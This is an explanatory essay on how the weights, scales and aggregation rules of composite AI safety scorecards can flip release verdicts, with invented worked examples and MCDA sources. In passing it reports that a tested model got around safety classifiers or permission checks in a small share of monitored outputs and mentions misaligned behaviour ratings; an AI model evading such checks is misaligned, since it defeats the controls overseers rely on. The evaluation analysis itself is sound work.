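# How sensitive AI release decisions are to the weights in composite safety scorecards

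## How a safety scorecard turns many metrics into one decision

An AI safety scorecard is a table of test results that helps a developer, a regulator or an outside evaluator judge whether an AI model is safe enough to release. Each row gives the model's score on one criterion, which covers one kind of harm, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over the model. Some scorecards combine these scores into a single composite score, usually a weighted average. The developer then compares the composite score with a cut-off, and the verdict is to release if the score is at or above it. A criterion's weight sets how much a point on that criterion counts relative to a point on another. Reasonable people choose different weights, and a release decision is sensitive to them if a defensible change in the weights reverses the verdict.

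The tools for studying this come mostly from multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), a field outside AI that studies decisions with several conflicting criteria. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave the first complete account of it in 1976, and analysts have since applied it to contentious problems such as where the United States should bury nuclear waste. The UK government's manual on the subject, *Multi-criteria analysis* (Dodgson, Spackman and colleagues, 2009), divides the work into eight steps: establish the context, list the options, choose criteria, score the options, weight the criteria, combine weights and scores, examine the results, and test how much the results change when the scores or weights change.

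AI developers' published policies for deciding whether to release a model, and with what safeguards, rely mainly on thresholds for each domain, so the weighted scorecard is partly a model of how a committee weighs evidence informally. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI considered test results and expert assessments together and concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

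### From test results to scores

The findings that a scorecard must combine include judgements, frequencies, comparisons and inconclusive results, which cannot be averaged as they stand. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, is a typical example of the reports that developers publish on their pre-release testing. On chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but that it fell short of replacing the rare experts needed for a novel one. Anthropic also reported that the model got around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. For misaligned behaviour overall, it rated the model slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Claude Mythos 5. On a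 test of automated influence campaigns, the model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its harm thresholds, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

The first step is to choose the criteria, which form the rows of the table. Dodgson and colleagues recommend as few as a well-founded decision allows, typically between six and twenty, though a decision about a nuclear waste site may need more than a hundred. They also say that a weighted average requires preference independence, which means that an assessor can score the options on one criterion without knowing their scores on the others. AI risks can plausibly fail this test. If an assessor can't say how bad strong hacking skills are without knowing how reliably the model obeys its operators, adding up separate scores for hacking and obedience will misstate the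 danger. The manual's simpler remedies are to merge the two criteria or to set a minimum that every option must reach.

Another problem is that duplicate rows give extra weight to whatever they measure. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026), a study of attacks on the safeguards of twelve language models, combines four sub-scores into a composite safety score. Two of the four have a correlation of 0.996, so the composite in effect counts the attack success rate (the share of attacks that get through) twice, as the paper notes. In general, if two indicators with weights w₁ and w₂ measure the same thing, that thing has a weight of w₁ + w₂, according to the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices of national performance. A high correlation alone does not prove duplication, though. Expensive cars tend to have more comfortable interiors,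 but a buyer can still care about price and comfort separately.

After choosing the criteria, the analyst scores each result. If a result has a natural unit, the analyst can draw a line or curve that converts it into points. If it has none, as with Anthropic's verbal judgement on biological weapons, an expert can rate the option directly from 0 to 100. Dodgson and colleagues warn that the best-qualified experts sometimes have a stake in the outcome, which may bias their ratings, perhaps without their noticing. This concern is relevant to AI because developers run most of these tests on their own models.

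### Putting the scores on a common scale

Normalisation means putting metrics with different units on a common scale before combining them. The OECD lists nine ways to do it. A common one, min-max scaling, fixes a worst and a best result for each metric and measures how far the model has travelled from one to the other:

s = 100 × (x − worst) / (best − worst)

Here x is the raw result and s is the score. If the worst attack success rate on the scale is 40% and the best is 0%, a model with a rate of 10% scores 75. The formula also reverses the scale where necessary, so a higher score always means a safer model.

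Choosing the end points is the difficult part. An analyst can take them from the models being compared, as *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* does, so that the best of its twelve models on each sub-score automatically gets 100. Gemini-2.5-Pro came first on all four sub-scores and has a composite of 100, which means only that it was the best of the twelve. Its score would have been lower if the pool had included a safer model, even with no change in its behaviour. The paper therefore presents the composite as a description of each model's profile, not as a calibrated measure.

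A release decision usually concerns one model at a time, and *Multi-criteria analysis* recommends fixed scales when options arrive this way. The analyst might set 100 at the best feasible result and 0 at the lowest acceptable one, and reject any option that scores below 0 on any criterion.

### What a weight means

The weighted average itself is simple. With n criteria,

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

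where sᵢ is the model's score on criterion i, wᵢ is the weight of that criterion, and the weights sum to 1.

If the score on criterion 1 falls by one point, the score on criterion 2 must rise by w₁/w₂ points to keep S constant. With weights of 0.4 and 0.1, that is four points. The ratio of two weights is therefore an exchange rate between points on the two scales, and only these ratios matter. In *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, Keeney (2002) similarly defines a value trade-off as how much an option must gain on one objective to compensate for doing less well on another.

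"Biology matters most" has no definite meaning until the scales are fixed, because a weight applies to points and the scale determines how much improvement a point represents. Suppose two teams both measure biological misuse by the share of hazardous requests that a model refuses. One team's scale runs from 0 points at no refusals to 100 points at 100% refusals. The other's runs from 0 points at 90% refusals to 100 points at 100%. Both teams agree that biology matters most and give it a weight of 0.4. If a model improves from 95% to 96%, its composite score rises by 0.4 points on the first team's scorecard and by 4 points on the second's, so the same improvement counts ten times as much despite the identical weight. Dodgson and colleagues compare the problem to temperature. Fahrenheit and Celsius both have a range from 0 to 100, but one Celsius degree covers nine-fifths as much change as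 one Fahrenheit degree.

*Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, concludes that analysts must not derive weights from importance alone. In its example, safety is important to a family choosing a car, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it does little to help them choose. The supplement recommends swing weighting instead. Participants pick the criterion on which the move from worst to best matters most to them and give that swing 100 points. They then rate every other swing against it, so one that matters half as much gets 50.

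Some methods do treat weights as plain importance. In the ELECTRE family, one option ranks above another if it beats it on enough criteria of sufficient weight, much like a weighted vote. *A new scaling MCDA procedure putting together pairwise comparison tables* (2019) contrasts these weights with those in value models such as the weighted average, where they express substitution rates. The OECD sees an inconsistency in common practice, because people usually think of weights as importance and then put them into a formula that treats them as trade-offs. A committee that weights everything equally still makes trade-offs, because equal weights set every exchange rate at one point for one point.

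### An invented model with two verdicts

The following model and its scores are invented. Scores run from 0 to 100, where higher is safer, and release requires a composite score of at least 70.

| Criterion | Score | Equal weight | Contribution | Unequal weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 55 | 0.25 | 13.75 | 0.4 | 22.0 |
| Cyber misuse | 62 | 0.25 | 15.5 | 0.3 | 18.6 |
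| Loss of control | 80 | 0.25 | 20.0 | 0.2 | 16.0 |
| Everyday harms | 95 | 0.25 | 23.75 | 0.1 | 9.5 |
| Composite score | | | 73.0 | | 66.1 |
| Verdict | | | Release | | Do not release |

Both committees have the same test results, but they reach different verdicts because their weights give the model different amounts of credit for good behaviour in everyday use. The unequal weights are plausible, since a group that gave the four swings 100, 75, 50 and 25 points would get them after dividing by the total of 250. A point gained in everyday use makes up for a full point lost on biological misuse under equal weights, but only a quarter of a point under the unequal weights.

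A developer who finds that kind of offsetting unacceptable can set a gate, a minimum score that a criterion must meet regardless of the other scores. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI agents, distinguishes mandatory gates of this kind from metrics used only for diagnosis.

At least one working tool leaves the weight to its user. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which concerns the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, combines a model's safety score s with an index of its general capability c:

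score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

The user sets w on the dashboard, and the software maps the resulting score to fixed grading bands. The score depends only on safety at w = 0 and only on capability at w = 1, where a more capable model scores lower. A hypothetical model with a safety score of 80 and a capability index of 50 would score 80 at w = 0, about 63 at w = 0.5 and 50 at w = 1. The formula multiplies its terms instead of adding them as the weighted average does, but the weight has the same kind of influence on the grade.

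### Two meanings of "elicitation"

Decision analysts and AI testers use the word "elicitation" for unrelated things. In decision analysis, weight elicitation means obtaining weights from people, and swing weighting is one procedure for doing it. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, written for British civil servants, uses the word in this sense when it describes a block of work meant to "elicit preferences of the decision stakeholders".

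Capability elicitation is the effort and technique testers use to bring out what a model can do. A model that declines to answer a question about weapons may still be able to answer it, so a test that stops at the refusal can miss that ability. Anthropic therefore has "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards, and one of these produced the inconclusive result on influence campaigns.

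Weight elicitation determines the weights wᵢ in the formula, and capability elicitation affects the scores sᵢ. A change in either can reverse the release decision. If more thorough testing of the invented model lowered its cyber score from 62 to 46, its composite score would fall from 73 to 69, below the cut-off, with the weights still equal.

### Ranking several models and passing one

*Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) describes the three types of decision problem identified by Bernard Roy, who developed the first ELECTRE method. The analyst looks for the best option in a choice problem, orders the options from best to worst in a ranking problem, and assigns each option to a predefined category in a sorting problem. AI leaderboards rank models, whereas a release decision is a sorting problem with two categories and one boundary between them. *Lexicographic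 optimization-based approaches to learning a representative model for multi-criteria sorting* (2024) gives the general form of sorting, in which the analyst adds up an option's value across the criteria and assigns the option to the category whose lower and upper thresholds enclose the total.

Most of the literature on weights, and nearly all government guidance, is about ranking options, not checking a score against a cut-off. A ranking depends only on the gaps between scores. Adding five points to every model's composite score doesn't change the order, but it lifts a model from 67 to 72, above a cut-off of 70.

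Changing the weights can change which option ranks first without changing which options pass. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* includes a worked example with four policy options and four criteria. When the weights change from 25, 50, 10 and 15% to 20, 60, 10 and 10%, Option A falls from 85 points to 82.5, while Option C rises from 78.5 to 83 and takes first place. If we add a pass mark of 70 points to the example, both options pass under either set of weights.

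An error in the guidance also produces the opposite case. Option C scores 40 on the first criterion in an early table but 80 in the later ones. With a score of 40, its total rises from 68.5 under the original weights to 75 under the revised ones, which moves it from a fail to a pass. The order of all four options stays the same, with Option A first. Showing that a ranking stays the same under new weights therefore doesn't show that a release verdict would.

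## The arithmetic of when weights change the verdict

Because the weights must sum to 1, any weight added to one criterion has to come from the others. The composite score is linear in the weights, so moving an amount d from criterion j to criterion i changes the composite by d(sᵢ − sⱼ), where sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on those criteria. In the invented model, moving 0.01 of weight from everyday harms to biological misuse adds 0.55 points and removes 0.95, so the composite falls by 0.4.

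To test how much one weight matters, analysts often change it and rescale the others in proportion, so the total stays the same. *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025), a survey of methods for handling uneven data sets, ranks papers on five criteria weighted 0.2 each, then changes each weight in turn to 0.1 or 0.3 and rescales the other four. Agreement between the old and new rankings, measured by Kendall's tau from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse, fell as low as 0.733. So some criteria had much more effect than others, despite their equal starting weights.

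The reason is visible in the formula. Let R be the weighted average of the other criteria, which stays constant when they keep their proportions. Then S = wᵢsᵢ + (1 − wᵢ)R, and S changes at a rate of sᵢ − R as wᵢ rises. Substituting for R gives

rate of change = (sᵢ − S) / (1 − wᵢ)

Changing a criterion's weight therefore moves the composite more when the criterion's score is far from the composite. In the invented model with equal weights, S is 73 and the rates are −24 for biological misuse, −14.7 for cyber misuse, +9.3 for loss of control and +29.3 for everyday harms. Adding 0.1 to the weight on everyday harms raises the composite by 2.9 points. Adding the same amount to loss of control raises it by only 0.9, because its score of 80 is close to 73.

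### Critical weights

Leverage reverses a verdict only if the composite is close enough to the cut-off. Suppose biological misuse has weight b and the other three criteria share the rest equally. Those three average 79, so the composite is S = 79 − 24b. It is 73 at b = 0.25 and falls to the cut-off of 70 at b = 0.375, so any larger weight on biological misuse blocks the release.

The weight at which the verdict changes is the critical weight. If T is the cut-off, wᵢ must change by (T − S)(1 − wᵢ) / (sᵢ − S) to reach its critical weight. The table gives the critical weights for the equal-weight and unequal-weight committees described earlier.

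| Criterion | Score | Equal weight | Release blocked if weight is | Unequal weight | Release allowed if weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 55 | 0.25 | above 0.375 | 0.4 | 0.189 or less |
| Cyber misuse | 62 | 0.25 | above 0.455 | 0.3 | never |
| Loss of control | 80 | 0.25 | never | 0.2 | 0.424 or more |
| Everyday harms | 95 | 0.25 | below 0.148 | 0.1 | 0.221 or more |

The second committee gives everyday harms the lowest weight, yet that weight needs the smallest change to reverse the verdict, from 0.1 to about 0.22. Cyber misuse has three times the weight but can't reverse the verdict at any value, because changing its weight can only move the composite from 66.1 to somewhere between 62, its own score, and 67.9, the average of the other three criteria. A committee that spends its time debating the largest weights may therefore be debating the wrong ones. This comparison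 measures changes in absolute terms, though. As a percentage of the starting weight, biology needs the smallest change, a cut of 53%, while the weight on everyday harms has to more than double.

*A Sensitivity Analysis Approach for Some Deterministic Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methods* (1997) set out a method for testing rankings in this way, and analysts still use the idea. *A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power* (2026), which assesses retired coal sites in the United States, calculates the smallest percentage change in one weight that swaps the ranks of two sites. The absolute change in the weight is the difference between the sites' overall values divided by the difference between their scores on that criterion. A positive result means the weight must be cut, which is impossible if the cut is larger than the weight.

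The same formula works for a release verdict if we treat the cut-off as an imaginary rival model that scores 70 on everything. For biology it gives (70 − 73) / (70 − 55) = −0.2, so the weight must rise by 0.2, from 0.25 to 0.45. The weights then sum to 1.2, and dividing by that total gives biology a final weight of 0.375.

Changing one weight at a time can make a verdict look more robust than it is. The smallest change that blocks the invented model moves weight from its best criterion to its worst. Moving 0.075 from everyday harms to biology is enough, which puts biology at 0.325, compared with the 0.375 needed when changing one weight at a time. The first committee's verdict still survives considerable disagreement about the weights. If every weight stays between 0.2 and 0.3, the lowest possible composite is 70.1, with biology and cyber at 0.3 and the other two at 0.2. Because the composite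 is linear, its lowest and highest values always occur at extreme combinations like this one, so an analyst can find them without sampling all the possible weights.

### When no weights matter

A weighted average can't be lower than its lowest component or higher than its highest. The weights can therefore change the verdict only if some scores are below the passing threshold of 70 and others are at or above it. The invented model has scores from 55 to 95, so its composite can take any value in that range, and some weights make it pass while others make it fail.

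For rankings, the equivalent condition is dominance, which means that one option is at least as good as another on every criterion and better on at least one. In *When Is Smaller Greener?*, Siraj and Barbati (2026) apply this to choosing a language model for an AI agent. They first remove every model that another one beats on energy, cost and time per completed task, and they use weights only if more than one model remains. A small, less reliable model can win on all three measures when tasks have few steps, while a more reliable one can do so when tasks are long, because failed attempts use up resources. Weights affect the choice only for tasks of intermediate length, where neither model wins on all three.

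Before discussing weights, a developer could check whether all of a release's scores fall on the same side of the 70-point cut-off. This check is reliable only if 70 points means "just acceptable" on every criterion.

### The argument that weights hardly matter

Well-known research in psychology suggests that people worry too much about weights. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared several ways of combining measurements to predict an outcome. A "proper" model uses the weights that best fit past data, usually found by regression, while an "improper" model uses weights chosen some other way, such as equal or random weights. The random weights varied in size but had the right sign, so a better test score always counted in a student's favour. The table shows the average correlation between predictions and outcomes.

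| Outcome predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

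Equal weights beat the human judges in every comparison, and they beat regression weights in three of the four comparisons that include both. Two of those three used the same 90 students, so together they provide less evidence than three independent comparisons would. Regression weights did clearly better in the fourth, which used data on 861 psychiatric patients.

Dawes attributes this to a "flat maximum", meaning that moving away from the best weights barely changes the predictions. Even if X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Dawes quotes an earlier paper's conclusion that the trick is to know which variables to look at "and then know how to add". The argument is still popular. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells Dawes's example of a formula for marital happiness, which is how often a couple have sex minus how often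 they argue. The result was positive for 28 of 30 happy couples and negative for all 12 unhappy ones.

*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) calculates how much predictive accuracy is lost by using equal weights. Suppose k uncorrelated predictors have the same spread, and their true weights are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. According to Wainer, replacing every weight with 0.5 loses less than k/96 of the variance in the outcome on average, or about 2% for two predictors. This is wrong by a factor of two. The average squared error of a weight drawn from that interval is 1/48, not 1/96, so the loss for two predictors is about 4%, which is still small. Wainer concluded that someone interested only in prediction will rarely need unequal weights.

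### Why a release verdict is different

Wainer's two conditions are that every predictor must point in the right direction and that the predictors should be positively correlated. A safety scorecard meets the first by making higher scores safer. In *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (1978), McClelland argued that real decisions usually fail the second. Once the dominated options are removed, each remaining option is better in some ways and worse in others, so the criteria tend to be negatively correlated.

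Using equal weights instead of the true ones can change the composite substantially when the criteria are negatively correlated. If two uncorrelated criteria have true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the equal-weight composite has a correlation of 0.89 with the true one. If the criteria instead have a correlation of −0.93, which McClelland considers typical of a moderate trade-off, the equal-weight composite accounts for only 12.4% of the variance in the true one.

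*Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement* (Newman, 1976) gives an example from a car-rating scheme by the Automobile Club of Southern California. The club had scored 24 cars on 11 attributes, some of which conflicted, such as fuel economy and acceleration. Newman compared the club's weights with three alternatives, and Kendall's tau between pairs of the resulting rankings was between 0.58 and 0.85. A Volvo came first under three of the four sets of weights, but equal weights put a BMW first that had tied for eighth under the club's own weights.

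Both sides of this debate have cited the Denver police's choice of which bullets to buy. Policymakers couldn't agree on the weights for stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders, so the analysts weighted them equally and found a bullet that everyone accepted. Dawes presents this as a success for equal weights. McClelland reduced the problem to stopping power against severity of injury and found that only three of the 80 bullets could rank first, whatever the weights. One ranks first if the weight on stopping power is below 0.33, another if it is between 0.33 and 0.54, and the third if it is above 0.54. Equal weights fall inside the middle range, but raising the weight on stopping power by just over 0.04 would have changed the choice. Removing the dominated bullets narrowed the choice more than the equal weights did, as a footnote in Dawes's own paper suggests.

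Some criteria for AI releases may conflict. Biology and cyber scores probably move together across models, since a more capable model is likely to be more useful for both kinds of misuse. But a more capable model may also make fewer everyday mistakes, which would raise its score for everyday harms as its misuse scores fell. McClelland's point about dominance also has a counterpart for a single model. If all of a model's scores are on one side of the cut-off, the verdict is the same whatever the weights, so the weights can matter only when a model scores well on some criteria and badly on others.

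The more serious problem is that the argument for equal weights concerns averages over many cases. Two composites can be highly correlated across a population and still disagree about a particular member. Suppose the four criteria are uncorrelated across models and have the same spread. The equal and unequal weights in the invented example then produce composites with a correlation of 0.91, which Dawes would consider close agreement. If the scores are also normally distributed around the cut-off, the two committees still reach opposite verdicts on about 13% of models, including the invented one.

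Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, give an example with randomly generated scores for eight cars, four of which are dominated. Among the other four, composite scores under equal weights have a correlation of 0.90 with those under weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, yet a different car comes first under each set. With a pass mark of 70, each of these two cars would pass under one set and fail under the other. One scores 77.25 under equal weights and 65.1 under unequal weights, while the other scores 66.25 and 78.7.

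Remus and Jenicke raised a related objection, that a correlation ignores the consequences of putting a case in the wrong category. Dawes replied that they wrote as if the choice were absolute, whereas most social choices are comparative. A university, for example, wants the best applicants for a fixed number of places. His defence is reasonable for admissions, but it doesn't cover a release verdict, which is an absolute choice.

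McClelland's more hopeful finding is that, for choosing the best option, weights in the right order usually lose little value even if their sizes are wrong. It has a similar limit, because agreement on the order doesn't settle the invented model's verdict. Suppose a committee agrees only that biology deserves at least as much weight as cyber, cyber at least as much as loss of control, and loss of control at least as much as everyday harms. The model's composite can then be anywhere from 55, with all the weight on biology, to 73, with equal weights.

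Part of the case for relaxed weighting still holds. A verdict that flips after a small change in the weights must be close to the cut-off under both sets, so the wrong verdict is a small error as the scorecard measures it. If the second committee's weights are correct, releasing the invented model is a mistake of 3.9 points. Whether that is a small mistake in practice depends on how much harm a point represents.

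### Stated weight and actual influence

A criterion's weight is also a poor guide to how much it affects a ranking. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a university dean who gives equal weights to publications, teaching and administration. If the three are uncorrelated but publication scores have seven times the variance of the others, publications account for 78% of the variance in the composite and the other two for 11% each. (The paper gives 1.6% for each of the others, but the three shares must add up to 100%.) Equalising the variances doesn't fully solve the problem. If teaching and administration are correlated at 0.7, each has a squared correlation of 0.66 with the composite, compared with 0.23 for publications, so a researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts about three times as much.

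To measure influence, Paruolo and colleagues use what they call the main effect: the share of the composite's variance that would disappear, on average, if one could hold a criterion fixed. In symbols, for a composite y and a criterion xᵢ,

main effect = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

Here E[y | xᵢ] is the average composite among cases with a given score on the criterion. If that average is linear in xᵢ, the main effect equals the squared correlation between the criterion and the composite.

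They calculated main effects for six published indices. The 2009 Human Development Index, which the United Nations uses to compare countries, gave its four indicators weights from 11% to 33%, but their main effects were all around 0.8. Countries that do well on one indicator tend to do well on the others, so the weights were "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, two components had the same weight, but one had a main effect of about two-thirds and the other less than a tenth, because some components were negatively correlated with others.

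Often, changing the weights can't fix such a mismatch. For four of the five indices tested for this, the only weights that would give each component its intended influence included negative ones, which would penalise countries or universities for doing well.

These results apply much more to rankings than to a single pass or fail, because a main effect depends on how scores vary across a population, and one model has no variance. If every model scored 95 for everyday harms, the criterion would have no influence on the ranking. With a weight of 0.25, however, it would still contribute 23.75 points towards the cut-off, so the other three criteria would need to average only 61.7 for a model to pass. A criterion that looks irrelevant on a leaderboard can therefore make a release much easier. Main effects would be more useful to a developer reviewing many past verdicts to see which criteria had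 caused the differences between models.

### Rescaling one criterion

Normalisation can reverse a verdict even when the model's behaviour and the stated weights stay the same. Suppose existing models score between 90 and 97 for everyday harms, and an analyst rescales this range to run from 0 to 100. The invented model's 95 becomes 100 × (95 − 90) / (97 − 90) = 71.4, and its equal-weight composite falls from 73 to 67.1, below the cut-off.

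A point on the new scale equals 0.07 of a point on the old one, so keeping the old trade-offs means multiplying the weight on everyday harms by 0.07 and then rescaling all four weights to sum to 1. This gives everyday harms a weight of about 0.023. People often fail to make this adjustment when they set weights by judgement. Adjusting the weights would be enough to preserve a ranking, but a release decision also needs a new cut-off, because the old scale gave every model credit for the first 90 points and the new one doesn't. With the adjusted weights, the invented model scores 65.8 against an equivalent cut-off of 61.9, so it passes as before.

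The equal weights Dawes recommends already involve a rescaling of this kind. Dawes warns that equal weighting is "nonsensical" unless the analyst first standardises the variables by measuring each in standard deviations from its average. Weights that are equal in standard deviations are generally unequal in points, so a committee that gives four criteria 0.25 each on fixed scales from 0 to 100 isn't following Dawes's advice. Paruolo and colleagues make a similar point about min-max scaling, which gives every criterion the same end points but leaves the variances unequal.

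These end points come from existing models, so the release of a worse model can turn another model's fail into a pass. If a competitor released a model that scored 85 for everyday harms, the span would widen to 85–97 and the invented model's score on that criterion would rise from 71.4 to 83.3. Its composite would rise to 70.1, and it would pass instead of failing.

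## Averages, vetoes and expected harm as ways to combine metrics

A weighted average is only one way to combine a scorecard's metrics, and choosing another can change the verdict while every weight stays the same. The main difference between the rules is how far a good score can offset a bad one. Several common rules are special cases of one formula, the power mean:

M = (Σ wᵢsᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

When p = 1, this is the ordinary weighted average. Lower values of p give more influence to low scores. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the lowest score as p goes to minus infinity. The table applies these rules with equal weights to the invented model, which scores 55 for biological misuse, 62 for cyber misuse, 80 for loss of control and 95 for everyday harms. The last column keeps the other three scores fixed.

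| Rule | Composite | Verdict at a cut-off of 70 | Points on everyday harms that offset one point lost on biology | Lowest biology score that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 73.0 | Release | 1 | 43.0 |
| Geometric mean | 71.3 | Release | about 1.7 | 51.0 |
| Harmonic mean | 69.8 | Do not release | about 3 | 55.6 |
| Minimum | 55.0 | Do not release | no number is enough | none, because cyber is at 62 |

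With the average, the number of points on everyday harms needed to offset a one-point loss on biology is the same at every score. With an equally weighted geometric mean, that number is about the ratio of the two scores, here 95/55, so it rises as the biology score falls. If biology scored 20, offsetting another lost point would take about 4.75 points on everyday harms. If biology scored 0, the composite would be 0 whatever the other scores.

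Choosing p is a value judgement, just as choosing weights is, and the harmonic mean reverses the decision with the same weights. The weights still matter under a stricter rule. The geometric mean is 71.3 under equal weights but 64.9 under the unequal ones, so the two committees still disagree.

The geometric mean also depends on where each scale's zero lies. Min-max scaling across existing models gives the worst model on each criterion a 0, so that model's geometric mean is 0 even if it is the best on every other criterion.

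### Gates and vetoes

Comparing the lowest criterion score with a cut-off is the same as gating every criterion with that cut-off as the floor. The invented model fails if the floor is 70 and passes if it is 50. Floors can also differ between criteria, and a scorecard can combine gates with a total score, as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale does.

In the ELECTRE methods, a veto can override the weighted vote. The analyst sets a veto threshold for each criterion. If option A is worse than option B by more than that threshold on any criterion, A can't outrank B, no matter how much weight the criteria favoring A carry. To sort options into categories, the analyst compares each option with a profile that marks the boundary between categories.

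If the profile is set at 70 on every metric, release might require a model to match or exceed it on metrics carrying at least half the total weight. The invented model meets this requirement under equal weights because it reaches 70 on loss of control and everyday harms, which together carry half the weight. It falls 15 points short on biology, so a veto threshold of 20 would allow release and a threshold of 10 would block it. With the profile fixed at 70, a veto threshold of 20 is equivalent to a minimum score of 50.

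Gates therefore move the value judgement from choosing weights to choosing floors. Biology floors of 50 and 60 lead to different decisions about the invented model, just as the two sets of weights did. Gates also imply extreme exchange rates between criteria, because no gain elsewhere makes up for a point missing below a floor, and extra points above it don't affect the decision. With floors of 50, a model that scores 50 on all four criteria passes, while one that scores 49 on biology and 100 on the rest fails.

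One advantage of floors is that specialists can set them separately. A biologist can decide how much help with weapons is intolerable without weighing it against rude or inaccurate answers in everyday use.

Gates also have the advantage that adding criteria to the scorecard never makes them easier to pass, because the existing minimum scores still apply. Under an equal-weight average, the invented model would fail with 59.3 if it scored 0 on biology, the worst possible score. Adding two more everyday criteria on which it scored 95, and weighting all six equally, would raise its average to 71.2, and it would pass.

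### False alarms and noisy tests

The same property makes gates costly for safe models. Every extra gate is another chance to fail by bad luck. If ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of wrongly failing a safe model, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If measurement error gives a safe model a 5% chance of failing each of twenty independent tests, the model has a 64% chance of failing at least one. A 5% rate is plausible for a model that is only narrowly safe. For example, a model with a true score of 55 will fall below a floor of 50 about 5% of the time if the measurement has a standard error of 3 points. A model far above every floor is much less likely to fail by chance.

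Tests that share a method or a set of prompts tend to go wrong together, which lowers the chance that at least one of them raises a false alarm. For ten tests that each have a 5% false alarm rate, that chance would be only 5% if they always failed together. It is about 25% if their errors are normally distributed and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. However, ten tests with the same blind spot can also miss the same danger.

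Averages are less sensitive to noise than minimums. If ten independent scores each have a standard error of 3 points, their equal-weight average has a standard error of less than 1. The minimum tends to select a score that noise has lowered. If a model's true score is 55 on all ten criteria, its lowest measured score will be about 50.4 on average.

A developer can reduce false alarms by making each gate easier to pass, but dangerous models then pass more often. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% across ten independent tests, the developer can allow each test a rate of only about 0.5%, which in this example lowers the working floor from 50 to about 47.3. A model with an unacceptable true score of 48 would then pass that gate 59% of the time, up from 25%. Allowing one retest and keeping the better result has a similar effect, raising the model's chance of passing from 25% to 44%. Whether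 a 40% false-alarm rate is too high depends on what an alarm leads to. A week of further testing is a small loss compared with a harmful release, but cancelling the model may not be.

Small samples make the noise worse. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common minimum thresholds for AI developers. One would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%.

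Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of that interval to be above zero, to stop a single lucky run from triggering this threshold. But with the type of interval they use, one success always puts the lower end above zero, however many attempts there were, so the requirement has no effect. The opposite error is also likely, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all ten attempts in 60% of evaluations.

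### A design with two thresholds

The burden of proof is the other way round in a system that Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *EnterpriseVal*, designed for companies deciding whether to rely on generative AI for a particular task. Each gated metric has an outer threshold, the minimum tolerable level, and a stricter inner threshold, at which the company could expand use without extra controls. The people responsible for the business process, the model and risk agree on both before they see the results. The decision then uses the unfavourable end of each metric's confidence interval:

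- If any metric misses its outer threshold, the company rejects the system.
- If all metrics meet their inner thresholds, the company can expand its use.
- Otherwise, it can use the system with enhanced review or a narrower scope.

A system must therefore be shown to be good enough, which takes data. If a model fails at a dangerous task in all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 31%. Ruling out a rate above 5% would take 72 attempts with no successes.

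Ali and colleagues also calculate a weighted total, but only to rank systems. They argue that letting metrics offset each other is reasonable in a ranking but not when a bank is deciding whether it can rely on a system. Each metric scores 0 at its outer threshold and 1 at its inner threshold, and its score is capped at 3 so that one outstanding result can't hide a weak one.

Their pilot in a global bank shows why they kept weights out of the decision. It compared Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4 at drafting credit memos. Llama led 2.59 to 2.45 under equal weights, while Gemini led 2.62 to 2.37 when unsupported statements and citations counted for more. The second pair of totals doesn't follow from the published results. The stated weights for the six metrics sum to 1.15, and after rescaling them Llama leads by only 2.40 to 2.39. If the two heavier metrics keep their weights and the other four share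 the remaining 0.45, Gemini leads 2.38 to 2.31, so the order still reverses, but Gemini's lead is smaller than reported.

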